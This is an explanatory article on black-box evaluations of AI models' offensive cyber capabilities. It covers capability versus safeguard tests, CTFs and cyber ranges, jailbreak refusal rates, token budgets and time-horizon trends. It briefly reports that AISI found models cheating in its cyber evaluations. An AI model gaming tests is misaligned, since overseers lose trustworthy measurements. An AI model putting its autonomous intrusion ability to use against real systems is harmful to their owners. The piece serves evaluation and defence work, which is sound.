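# Black-box testing of AI models for cyber misuse, and the expertise it requires

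## What is a black-box test for cyber misuse?

A black-box test for cyber misuse checks whether an AI model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The tester gives the model tasks or requests and studies its responses, without looking inside the model. AI companies test their own models this way, and outside evaluators such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test them too. The results help companies decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports that every member firm has published a policy naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Two concerns recur in those policies: that a model could let people with little security training mount sophisticated attacks, and that a model could carry out a whole attack without human guidance.

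### What the tester can see

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The weights, and the activity they produce while the model runs, are called its internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts testers' access to a model into three levels.

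| Access | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal quantities, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or train the model further on data of the tester's choosing |
| White-box | Read and alter the model's internal activity in full, and train it towards any objective |

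Black-box access carries the least security risk for a company, though it also gives the least certainty about what a model can do.

A black-box test can be run with the model's safeguards on or off. Safeguards are the protections a developer adds against misuse: training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account controls. A tester who can't see the model's internals may still work with a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the refusal training, or with the cyber classifiers (the filters that catch harmful cyber requests and outputs) switched off. Charnock and colleagues classify both arrangements as black-box access. They classify reading a classifier's verdicts on each message as grey-box access, and inspecting the classifier directly as white-box access.

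Published reports can leave it unclear which version the testers used. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) surveyed company disclosures and found phrases such as "low-refusal" and "without guardrails" used without clear definitions. In one set of cybersecurity tests by Meta, models supposedly without guardrails kept refusing requests. Refusals can distort the score because they can look the same as failures in a table of results. Part of the problem is that developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so a version without safeguards may not exist unless someone makes one.

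### The vocabulary of attacks

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how a system is set up, that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. According to the Frontier Model Forum, nearly every member company treats the discovery of new zero-day exploits as a major warning sign, because it is a clear step up from using publicly known vulnerabilities.

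A single exploit is rarely enough for an intrusion, which usually runs through several stages, such as learning about the target, getting in, gaining wider permissions, moving between machines, and finally stealing or damaging something. This sequence is called the attack chain, or kill chain. Skill at one stage does not guarantee skill at the next. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account of its first year of testing, reported that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area does not rule out strong performance in another.

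Two kinds of exercise are very common. In a capture-the-flag task, or CTF, the model has to recover a hidden string of text, the "flag", from a target computer system. The puzzle is self-contained, and a program can score it by checking whether the model found the string. A cyber range is a larger, simulated network of computers in which the model must link many steps together to reach a goal. This is closer to a real intrusion, although the Frontier Model Forum points out that such ranges may lack the defenders a real attacker would face.

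Both exercises normally test an AI agent rather than a bare chatbot, which can describe steps but not carry them out. An agent is a model inside a software framework, often called scaffolding, that lets it run commands, read the results, and try again.

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the tools already available, such as a search engine. An accurate answer from a model may provide very little uplift if the same answer is the first result of a web search. The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model's help, another attempts it without, and the researchers compare the results.

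All of this knowledge is dual-use, because someone who wants to repair a flaw has to find it first, just as an attacker does. A high score on a CTF therefore shows skill, but not what anyone will do with it.

### What the model can do, and what the deployed system will do

Testers with black-box access can run two kinds of test, and much confusion about published results comes from mixing them up. A capability test measures what a model can do with its safeguards off or reduced. A safeguard test measures whether the deployed system, with its safeguards on, still gives a misuser meaningful help. Bowen and colleagues call these "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" evaluations, respectively.

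Capability tests and safeguard tests of the same model can give very different results, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a capability test on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network with strengthened security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra compromised the network in every completed run without human help. The testers had disabled its cyber safeguards, and they caution that the result does not reflect performance in public deployment. The safeguard test result comes from OpenAI, which reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its evaluations of cyber jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's protections. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

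The two results are compatible. Astra's deployed system usually refuses when a member of the public asks for help with an attack, but the underlying model can break into a fairly well-defended network. The 91.5% figure covers requests that OpenAI chose, and it doesn't show how useful the answers to the other 8.5% were or whether another layer of protection would have caught them.

Putting the two questions together gives four combinations, which Bowen and colleagues set out with their consequences for release.

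- A model that lacks dangerous capabilities and refuses reliably poses the least risk. It is probably safe even as an open-weight release, in which anyone can download the model and train the refusals away, because there is little behind the refusals to uncover.
- A model that lacks dangerous capabilities but complies with harmful requests may still be safe to release. The weak refusals are a warning about the developer's methods, and the same methods on a stronger successor could leave real danger exposed.
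- A dangerous model behind strong safeguards may be acceptable as a service that the company runs on its own computers. The risk now depends on the safeguards holding and on nobody stealing the weights, and an open-weight release is out of the question.
- A dangerous model with weak safeguards is the worst case. Bowen and colleagues would want stronger protections before any release at all.

Astra belongs in the third group, according to its developer, OpenAI. *Safety overview* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new exploits for them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI still released it broadly, with strengthened protections.

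Where a model falls on the grid depends on how much ability someone decides is dangerous. Bowen and colleagues tried their scheme on four older models, using questions about hazardous chemistry in place of cyber tasks. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and the other three with 10–15%. If 60% accuracy is too much, GPT-4o falls into the worst group and o1 into the capable but protected one. If anything up to 80% is tolerable, none of the four is dangerous, and GPT-4o has a refusal problem to fix before the next model. The compliance figures come from only 39 questions, so the exercise illustrates the scheme better than it judges those models, but the results would depend on the threshold however many questions were used.

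Even the "not dangerous" label is provisional. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

Bowen and colleagues argue that it is worth testing both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, even if a developer needs only one convincing argument that release is safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three such arguments: inability (the system cannot do the harmful thing), control (it cannot do it given the safeguards around it), and trustworthiness (it could do harm but consistently behaves well). A capability test that finds nothing supports the inability argument, so a developer could stop there. Bowen and colleagues consider the second test still worth running because refusal rates on a harmless model help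 to predict how well the same safeguards will work on a dangerous one, and a capability test shows how bad things would get if the safeguards failed.

Their reply seems right, and rapid progress has strengthened it. In late 2024, developers still justified release largely by arguing that their models weren't capable enough to be dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest cyber range, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every attempt. Once a company itself rates a model Critical, it can no longer argue that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, so the case for release depends much more on the safeguards.

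### What "adversarial" means

These tests are often called adversarial, meaning that the tester acts as a determined misuser. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes red-teaming, the most common form, as assigning people to think like a hostile user and challenge a system in that role. An ordinary user might give up after a poor answer, but a determined misuser rephrases the request, breaks the job into parts, brings in other tools and comes back the next day. A test that stops at the first poor answer therefore reveals little about what such a person could do.

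The tester's role differs a little between the two kinds of test. In a safeguard test, the tester tries to get past the model's protections. In a capability test, those protections are already off or reduced, so the tester tries to draw out the model's best performance, on the assumption that a serious attacker would do the same. Testers can also define the role more or less tightly. The AI Security Institute has used both scenario-based probing, where experts check whether a model helps with the defined steps of a particular crime, and goal-based probing, where they start from a broad aim and see how far the model gets.

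### Whose skill?

Statements about how much skill cyber misuse "requires" can refer to the skill of the test's developer, the person who runs the test and reads the results, or the hypothetical attacker.

The test's developer has to turn a threat model, an account of who might attack whom and how, into tasks that a model can attempt and a scorer can mark. That takes knowledge of both computer security and how AI models behave, and the same person doesn't always have both. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rates the skill needed to develop black-box adversarial tests of cyber misuse as medium.

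Running a test takes different skills from building one. The tester has to get the agent working, notice when a failure is really a refusal or a broken tool, and judge what a score means by comparing it with the scores of other models or human experts. In practice the two jobs overlap. Thurnherr and colleagues note that interpreting a result accurately can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built, and that drawing out a model's abilities by hand often means adjusting the method for each model, which is both development and testing.

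A black-box test for cyber misuse assumes a level of attacker skill, and company policies differ on what that level should be. In the Frontier Model Forum's summary, Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled actor, for example someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber work, while Microsoft's top level covers both low-skilled attackers and well-resourced experts. The assumed skill affects the result, because help that greatly improves a beginner's chances may save an expert only ten minutes. It also affects the test's design. For tests concerned with inexperienced attackers, the AI Security Institute suggests using prompts that reflect that inexperience, perhaps taken from recorded conversations between such users and AI systems.

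So building a test of what a novice could do may take an expert. An attacker may also still need skill even when an agent completes a cyber range on its own. Specialists set up the agent, chose its tools and turned off its safeguards, and an attacker would have to do the equivalent of each or find someone who had. Goldstein and Sastry make the general point that the likelihood of misuse depends on the attacker's skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model. A black-box test measures the model directly but accounts for the attacker only through the test developer's assumptions.

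## How is a capability test built, run and scored?

Testers start with a threat model, choose tasks, agree terms of access with the developer, set a computing budget, run each task several times, score the attempts, read through what the model did and write a report. Choices at any of these steps can change the final score, so two competent groups can test the same model and publish quite different figures.

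### Starting from a threat

The threat model determines what the testers need to find out. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating has a fairly specific threshold. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. A security quiz can't show either ability. A puzzle built around one flawed program gives some evidence of the first but very little of the second, which needs to be tested on a network with real protections.

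The threat model is also why many testers write their own tasks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, recalls that the institute commissioned custom CTFs before it adapted any public ones, because it believed it understood the risks it wanted to model better than the organisers of a hacking competition did. Players also post solutions to public CTFs online, so those solutions may end up in a model's training data. But public CTFs provide a free human comparison, because hundreds of people may already have attempted them and the results show how long the first solution took. For its custom tasks, AISI has to find people to solve them.

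### What each kind of task measures

Evaluators have roughly five kinds of test to choose from.

| Type | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | What the model knows about security | Whether the model can act on that knowledge |
| CTFs | One skill, or a short series of skills, against a small target | Exploring a large network, avoiding detection, causing effects beyond finding a string |
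| Tasks built on known flaws | Exploiting real bugs in real software | Finding flaws nobody has reported, and the rest of the attack |
| Cyber ranges | Linking many steps into a long attack | Usually the initial break-in and any active defenders |
| Human studies | How much people gain from using the model | What the model could do with nobody guiding it |

Knowledge questions take the least effort, because a program can generate and mark them in bulk. But *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) notes that it is hard to write questions that resist memorisation and still resemble offensive work. Many evaluations used knowledge questions in 2023, when AISI was designing its own, but AISI moved almost straight to CTFs.

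AISI now has 96 of these self-contained tasks, which it calls its narrow suite. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines their four difficulty levels by the experience a person would need. In the 70-task subset that AISI keeps for comparisons over time, 18 tasks suit someone technical with little security background, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten, and 8 an expert with more than ten. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI built the advanced tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. These tasks cover skills including cryptography, writing exploits, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

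Ghanem lists several ways CTFs fail to reproduce a real intrusion. Many run only on Linux servers, while company networks also have Windows machines. The target is at most a handful of computers that can all connect to one another, with few false trails and no monitoring to avoid. Competition organisers leave out the slow exploration that takes up much of a real attack because it would bore the players. Ghanem thinks this dull work is especially worth measuring because it may be where a model's work differs most from a person's.

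A task built on a known flaw uses a real bug that someone has already reported. This is more realistic than a planted weakness, but the model's training data may have included the bug, its fix and discussions of both. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of this type, and 39% after OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The score may have dropped because the model remembered the older bugs, because the newer bugs are harder, or both. The two scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

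Ranges reveal failures that single tasks miss. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate operational risk. But these failures seem to suggest that such tests overestimate it, because a model that can do every part of an operation but not the whole is less dangerous than its scores on the parts suggest. Ranges are useful in either case. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* adds that many single-task benchmarks are close to saturation, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer tells them apart. A range that is too easy can have the same problem. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests that go beyond CTFs and passive targets to include active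 defenders.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a human uplift study in biology in which non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Such trials need participants who resemble the attackers in the threat model, and they take longer than automated runs. In cyber, researchers can run them on phishing or fraud, but Ghanem said in early 2025 that AISI's cyber team was doing fewer of them because the evidence for those risks was already fairly good.

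When time is short, an expert can probe the model by hand, for instance by picking a hard task and seeing how many hints the model needs. The findings are qualitative, and AISI uses them mainly to decide what to test more rigorously.

### Where would AI make an attack cheaper?

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind think evaluators have chosen tasks too haphazardly. They say existing tests measure particular skills without covering all the phases of an attack, and the scores give defenders little idea of what to do. For example, if a model does well at reverse engineering, a company may not know whether to make its software harder to take apart, change its incident response plans, or treat the result as a niche concern.

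The DeepMind team proposes measuring the costs of an attack. Some stages of an attack have always been so slow or specialised that they kept most attackers out. For example, finding a zero-day can take experts months. If AI makes such a stage much faster or easier, many more people will be able to carry out attacks that depend on it. The team adapts its method from the way economists measure inflation, by tracking the price of a representative basket of goods. The method has four steps.

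1. **Choose a basket of typical attacks.** The team drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, along with incident databases and advice from outside experts. It favoured attacks that are common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. The paper counts seven types and lists six: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, attacks on databases through websites, and zero-day attacks.
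2. **Find the bottlenecks.** The framework divides an attack into seven phases, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's final objective. For each phase, the analyst asks what it costs a human attacker in time, labour and specialist knowledge, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets.
3. **Write tests for those bottlenecks.** Each test simulates the relevant conditions and measures things like the success rate, or the time the model takes compared with a person or an ordinary tool.
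4. **Combine the results.** The evaluator weights the measurements by how common or critical each attack is, which gives a "cost differential score" for the model.

The team and outside partners wrote 50 new challenges. In some, the model has to exploit a flaw in a single system. In others, it has to carry out an operation without setting off monitoring, or reach a goal across a network. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 12 of the 50 and none of the 12 hardest. It solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (staying hidden), 30% in malware development, 11% in information gathering and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. The team suggests that the model did best at staying hidden partly because those tasks rarely need a long series of commands typed without error.

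The results are old now, but breaking scores down by skill is still useful. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on network attack challenges and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94%, 85% and 51%. Irregular's tasks differ from DeepMind's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Even so, the order has reversed, with exploitation the weakest skill in 2025 and evasion the weakest of these three in 2026. The evasion score barely changed between the two latest models. A single average would have hidden this weakness, which suggests that spending on intrusion detection is still worthwhile.

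The framework's weak point is using scores to estimate how much time and money a model would save an attacker. The results for Gemini are mostly solve rates, and a 40% solve rate doesn't measure those savings. Measuring them would again require a human study, which would time people on the same task with and without the model.

### Access, budget and repeated runs

A tester needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Ghanem says that AISI often has only a short window before release, which is one reason it invested early in automated tests. The terms of access also determine whether the safeguards are on and which version of the model the tester receives. Results can differ greatly between versions. In April 2026, AISI published its first cyber results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It later received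 a newer checkpoint, or saved state, of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported much stronger results for that checkpoint, though the product name had not changed.

Testing open-weight models requires no such agreement, but refusals can still interfere with it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, mostly in reverse engineering.

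Evaluators then set a budget by capping the turns, tokens, time or money an agent may use, which AISI says keeps tests affordable and comparable. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI has allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt to compare models over time on its narrow suite, 50 million for the harder CTFs and 100 million for ranges. DeepMind's team instead allowed 30 interactions with the target, each limited to one command. At the prices AISI used in July 2026, a 100-million-token range run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

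Testers repeat each task because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. AISI's recent CTF results are averages over five attempts per task, and its main range results are averages over ten. DeepMind's team made 1,270 attempts at its 50 challenges, or about 25 each. More repeats give a steadier average but cost more. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that stops repeating tasks once their estimates have settled and keeps running those with the most uncertain results.

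The target should also start each attempt in the same state. RAND's researchers saw one model use progress that a different model had already made, which saved it time and money. Reusing progress this way would inflate the score when runs are supposed to be independent, though it is relevant to real attacks on partly repaired systems.

### Scoring, transcripts and the report

DeepMind's team counted a CTF as solved if the flag appeared anywhere in the model's command, the command's output or the model's own text. This all-or-nothing scoring gives an agent that stalls just before the end the same zero as one that never got started. Evaluators can give partial credit by dividing a task into checkpoints, and they usually do this on ranges. Some work still needs human judgement. In early 2025, AISI's experts graded malware by hand because a model could use so many different techniques that this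 was the fastest way to learn anything useful.

A transcript is the record of everything the agent wrote, ran and received during an attempt. By reading transcripts, testers can tell whether an attempt failed because the agent lacked skill or because a tool was broken. They can also catch cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. DeepMind's team identified two common kinds of failure in Gemini's attempts. Gemini often made small mistakes in its commands, such as inventing an option that a tool did not have, which were more likely to make an attempt fail on longer tasks. A better interface might fix these mistakes. Gemini also fell back on generic strategies or kept trying slight variations of the same idea, which a better interface wouldn't fix.

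Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts in full. Ghanem describes automatic graders that review an agent's progress and summarise where it got stuck. AISI's Transect tool helps evaluators choose what to investigate, then check their interpretation against the record. Defenders can also use the transcripts to learn what an AI intruder's activity looks like on a network.

The report should give enough of the set-up for a reader to interpret the score: the model version, the state of the safeguards, the budget, the number of attempts and the differences between the test and a real target. AISI publishes most of this but withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't simply repeat the work. Government institutes do compare methods with each other. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants from eight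 countries and the European Commission tested agents together, with UK AISI leading the cybersecurity strand. Their main purpose was to find problems in the methods, and the models' scores were secondary.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent begins inside the network without login details and must reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). In recent posts, AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put the figure at 14, so the estimate is rough.

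AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of full solves. The average was more useful while no model could finish. With 10 million tokens, it rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best single run in that study, at any budget, reached step 22. Because the steps differ in length, that run covered 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the work, or about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need by the paper's estimate.

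Full solves show whether a model can complete the whole attack. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The seven unsuccessful attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps with the same budget.

| Model | The Last Ones, full solves | Cooling Tower, full solves |
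|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5, first results | 2 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 post | 3 of 10 | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank GPT-5.5 against the first version of Mythos. There is stronger evidence that the newer Mythos checkpoint is a real improvement, because it also solved the second range, which no model had done before.

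That second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. In AISI's study of models released up to February 2026, the most recent ones completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 steps. The first version of Mythos then also failed to finish, but AISI warns against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the range. GPT-5.5 got stuck there too. A partial score on a long chain may be weak evidence of a model's skill at the later steps.

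Evaluators cannot tell from the step count alone why an agent stalled. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stopped advancing. AISI notes that such a stall could come from lacking the security skill for a particular step or from failing to sustain a long plan.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company. They start after the attacker has gained a foothold, they have no active defenders, and they don't penalize the agent for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range.

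### Results on expert-level CTFs

No model could complete AISI's expert-level CTFs before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. A few weeks after that, AISI published its GPT-5.5 results with a comparison in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

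The 2.8-point gap between the two leaders is within the statistical margin of error, as The Decoder notes, and Mythos's two published figures differ by more than 2.8 points. All four percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks attempted five times each. If that is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 75 attempts and Mythos on 72, both well ahead of GPT-5.4 at about 55.

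### From task scores to a time horizon

A success rate depends on which tasks are in the suite, so it is hard to compare across years or explain to a minister. A time horizon converts these results into a length of human working time. The research non-profit METR developed the method for software tasks, and AISI applies it to its narrow cyber suite.

AISI first assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It has timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all of them and fits a curve to the results, on the assumption that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In its simplest form, the curve is

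p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls off. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) equals 0.8. This works out as h × (1/4)^(1/b), so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. In other words, AISI would expect it to succeed four times in five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

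Fitting the curve requires tasks of very different lengths, so that weak and strong models each have both successes and failures. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an independent application of METR's method, therefore combined five datasets, with tasks ranging from terminal commands that take a person under a minute to challenges that take several hours.

AISI estimates the pace of progress by plotting the horizons of the best models by date and fitting an exponential curve. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, at 80% reliability. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second.

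AISI describes the change as an acceleration, but the two estimates cover different periods. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which published the 8-month figure, tracked models from early 2023, while the later estimate starts with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The earlier figure also relied entirely on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Still, the faster rate doesn't depend on any one model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. Other groups' results show similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a separate cyber study by Lyptus Research, which used ten professional security experts and found a doubling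 time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both of AISI's trend lines. It is hard to say how far above, because the method uses a model's failures to locate the point where its reliability drops, and these two rarely failed. Only six of the suite's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them.

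Without the low token cap, too few attempts would fail to calculate a horizon. The cap also makes the horizon much shorter. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the frontier horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. In May 2026, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend, and it began work on harder ranges with active defences.

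## How much does a result depend on compute, attempts and chance?

The token cap affects other results besides time horizons. Any capability score describes a model together with the tools, instructions, computing budget and number of attempts it had. Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of this combination. If evaluators do it poorly, a capable model looks weak, and readers can't detect the mistake from the score alone.

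How much elicitation a test needs depends on its purpose. To compare models over several years, testers want the same set-up each time, even if it isn't a very good one. AISI keeps the agent framework simple and the token cap low when it measures time horizons, although both lower the scores. To judge what an attacker could do with a model, testers need something close to the best set-up that attacker could afford. A score produced for the first purpose will usually be too low for the second.

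### Larger token budgets

Until late 2025, testers could reasonably keep token budgets small because many models stopped making progress early. These models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes how AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true.

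AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released up to and including November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of acting and reading the result. Success rates kept rising as the budgets grew. Newer models made better use of the larger budgets and could work productively with 10 to 50 times the budgets typical in the field. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With the lower cap, testers would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

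AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here b is the number of percentage points gained each time the budget doubles. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. Each further gain of 5.4 points would take twice as many extra tokens as the one before, so the next would take another 50 million and the one after that another 100 million. This pattern must eventually end, since a success rate can't exceed 100%.

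Individual runs are cheap, but repeating them adds up. AISI's runs averaged about $10 at the 50-million-token limit, and none reached $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. At $10 a run, attempting 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 per model.

Irregular proposes estimating what an attack would cost by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a run costs $10 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $50. With a tiny token budget, the cost per success is very high because almost every run fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go into runs that have already gone wrong. Irregular and AISI both saw this dip on their difficult tasks, and AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. That seems right for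 estimating an attacker's costs, but the lowest point doesn't mark the limit of what a model can do, because the model may still solve new tasks with a larger budget.

On AISI's two cyber ranges, using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved the agent's performance by up to 59%, and AISI notes that this required no particular technical skill from the operator.

AISI and Irregular had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely, and they couldn't determine exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the agent frameworks. Later results are consistent with theirs, though. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers ten models on 71 of AISI's tasks, with five attempts at each. All ten were still improving at the 50-million-token cap, by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so their scores at the cap are lower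 bounds.

Models seem to gain more from extra compute on cyber tasks than on most other tasks. In the same study, models answering hard medical questions gained almost nothing from budgets hundreds of times larger than usual. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing whether an exploit works.

### Higher caps and the pace of progress

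AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from July 2026, relates the token budget to the length of a task. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens used in any successful run. The tokens needed grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise much faster than the fitted relationship, so the rule is best treated as very approximate.

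A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, one of the long tasks, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A fixed cap also holds back newer models more than older ones, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

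The newest models gain the most from a higher token cap, so raising the cap makes progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher cap and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

Even the lower-cap figure is much shorter than the 4.7 months AISI estimated in February with the same cap, probably because the newer estimate covers later models, including GPT-5.5. The difference between 4.7 months and 40 days therefore probably reflects the newer models as well as the change in budget.

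The exact rate at the higher cap is uncertain. The 14-hour frontier horizon at 50 million tokens is longer than any task in AISI's suite as of May. At that time, AISI couldn't calculate a horizon without the low cap. The July estimates use a penalised fit, a statistical method that can produce a number even when there are few failures, but the result then depends more on the method's assumptions. The evidence that a low cap hides progress is stronger than the evidence for any particular doubling time.

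AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### What an attacker can add later

After testers settle on a set-up, run the test and publish, an attacker can keep working on the agent. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how far someone with a small computing budget could improve an offensive agent without expert advice or help from a stronger model. The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, set the budget at eight hours of computing on one high-end AI chip, or less than $36.

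The original agent used an open-weight model and solved 58% of the test challenges on a single attempt. Within the budget, the researchers raised its success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. The largest improvements came when the agent could try a challenge more than once, so some of the gain comes from extra attempts rather than greater skill.

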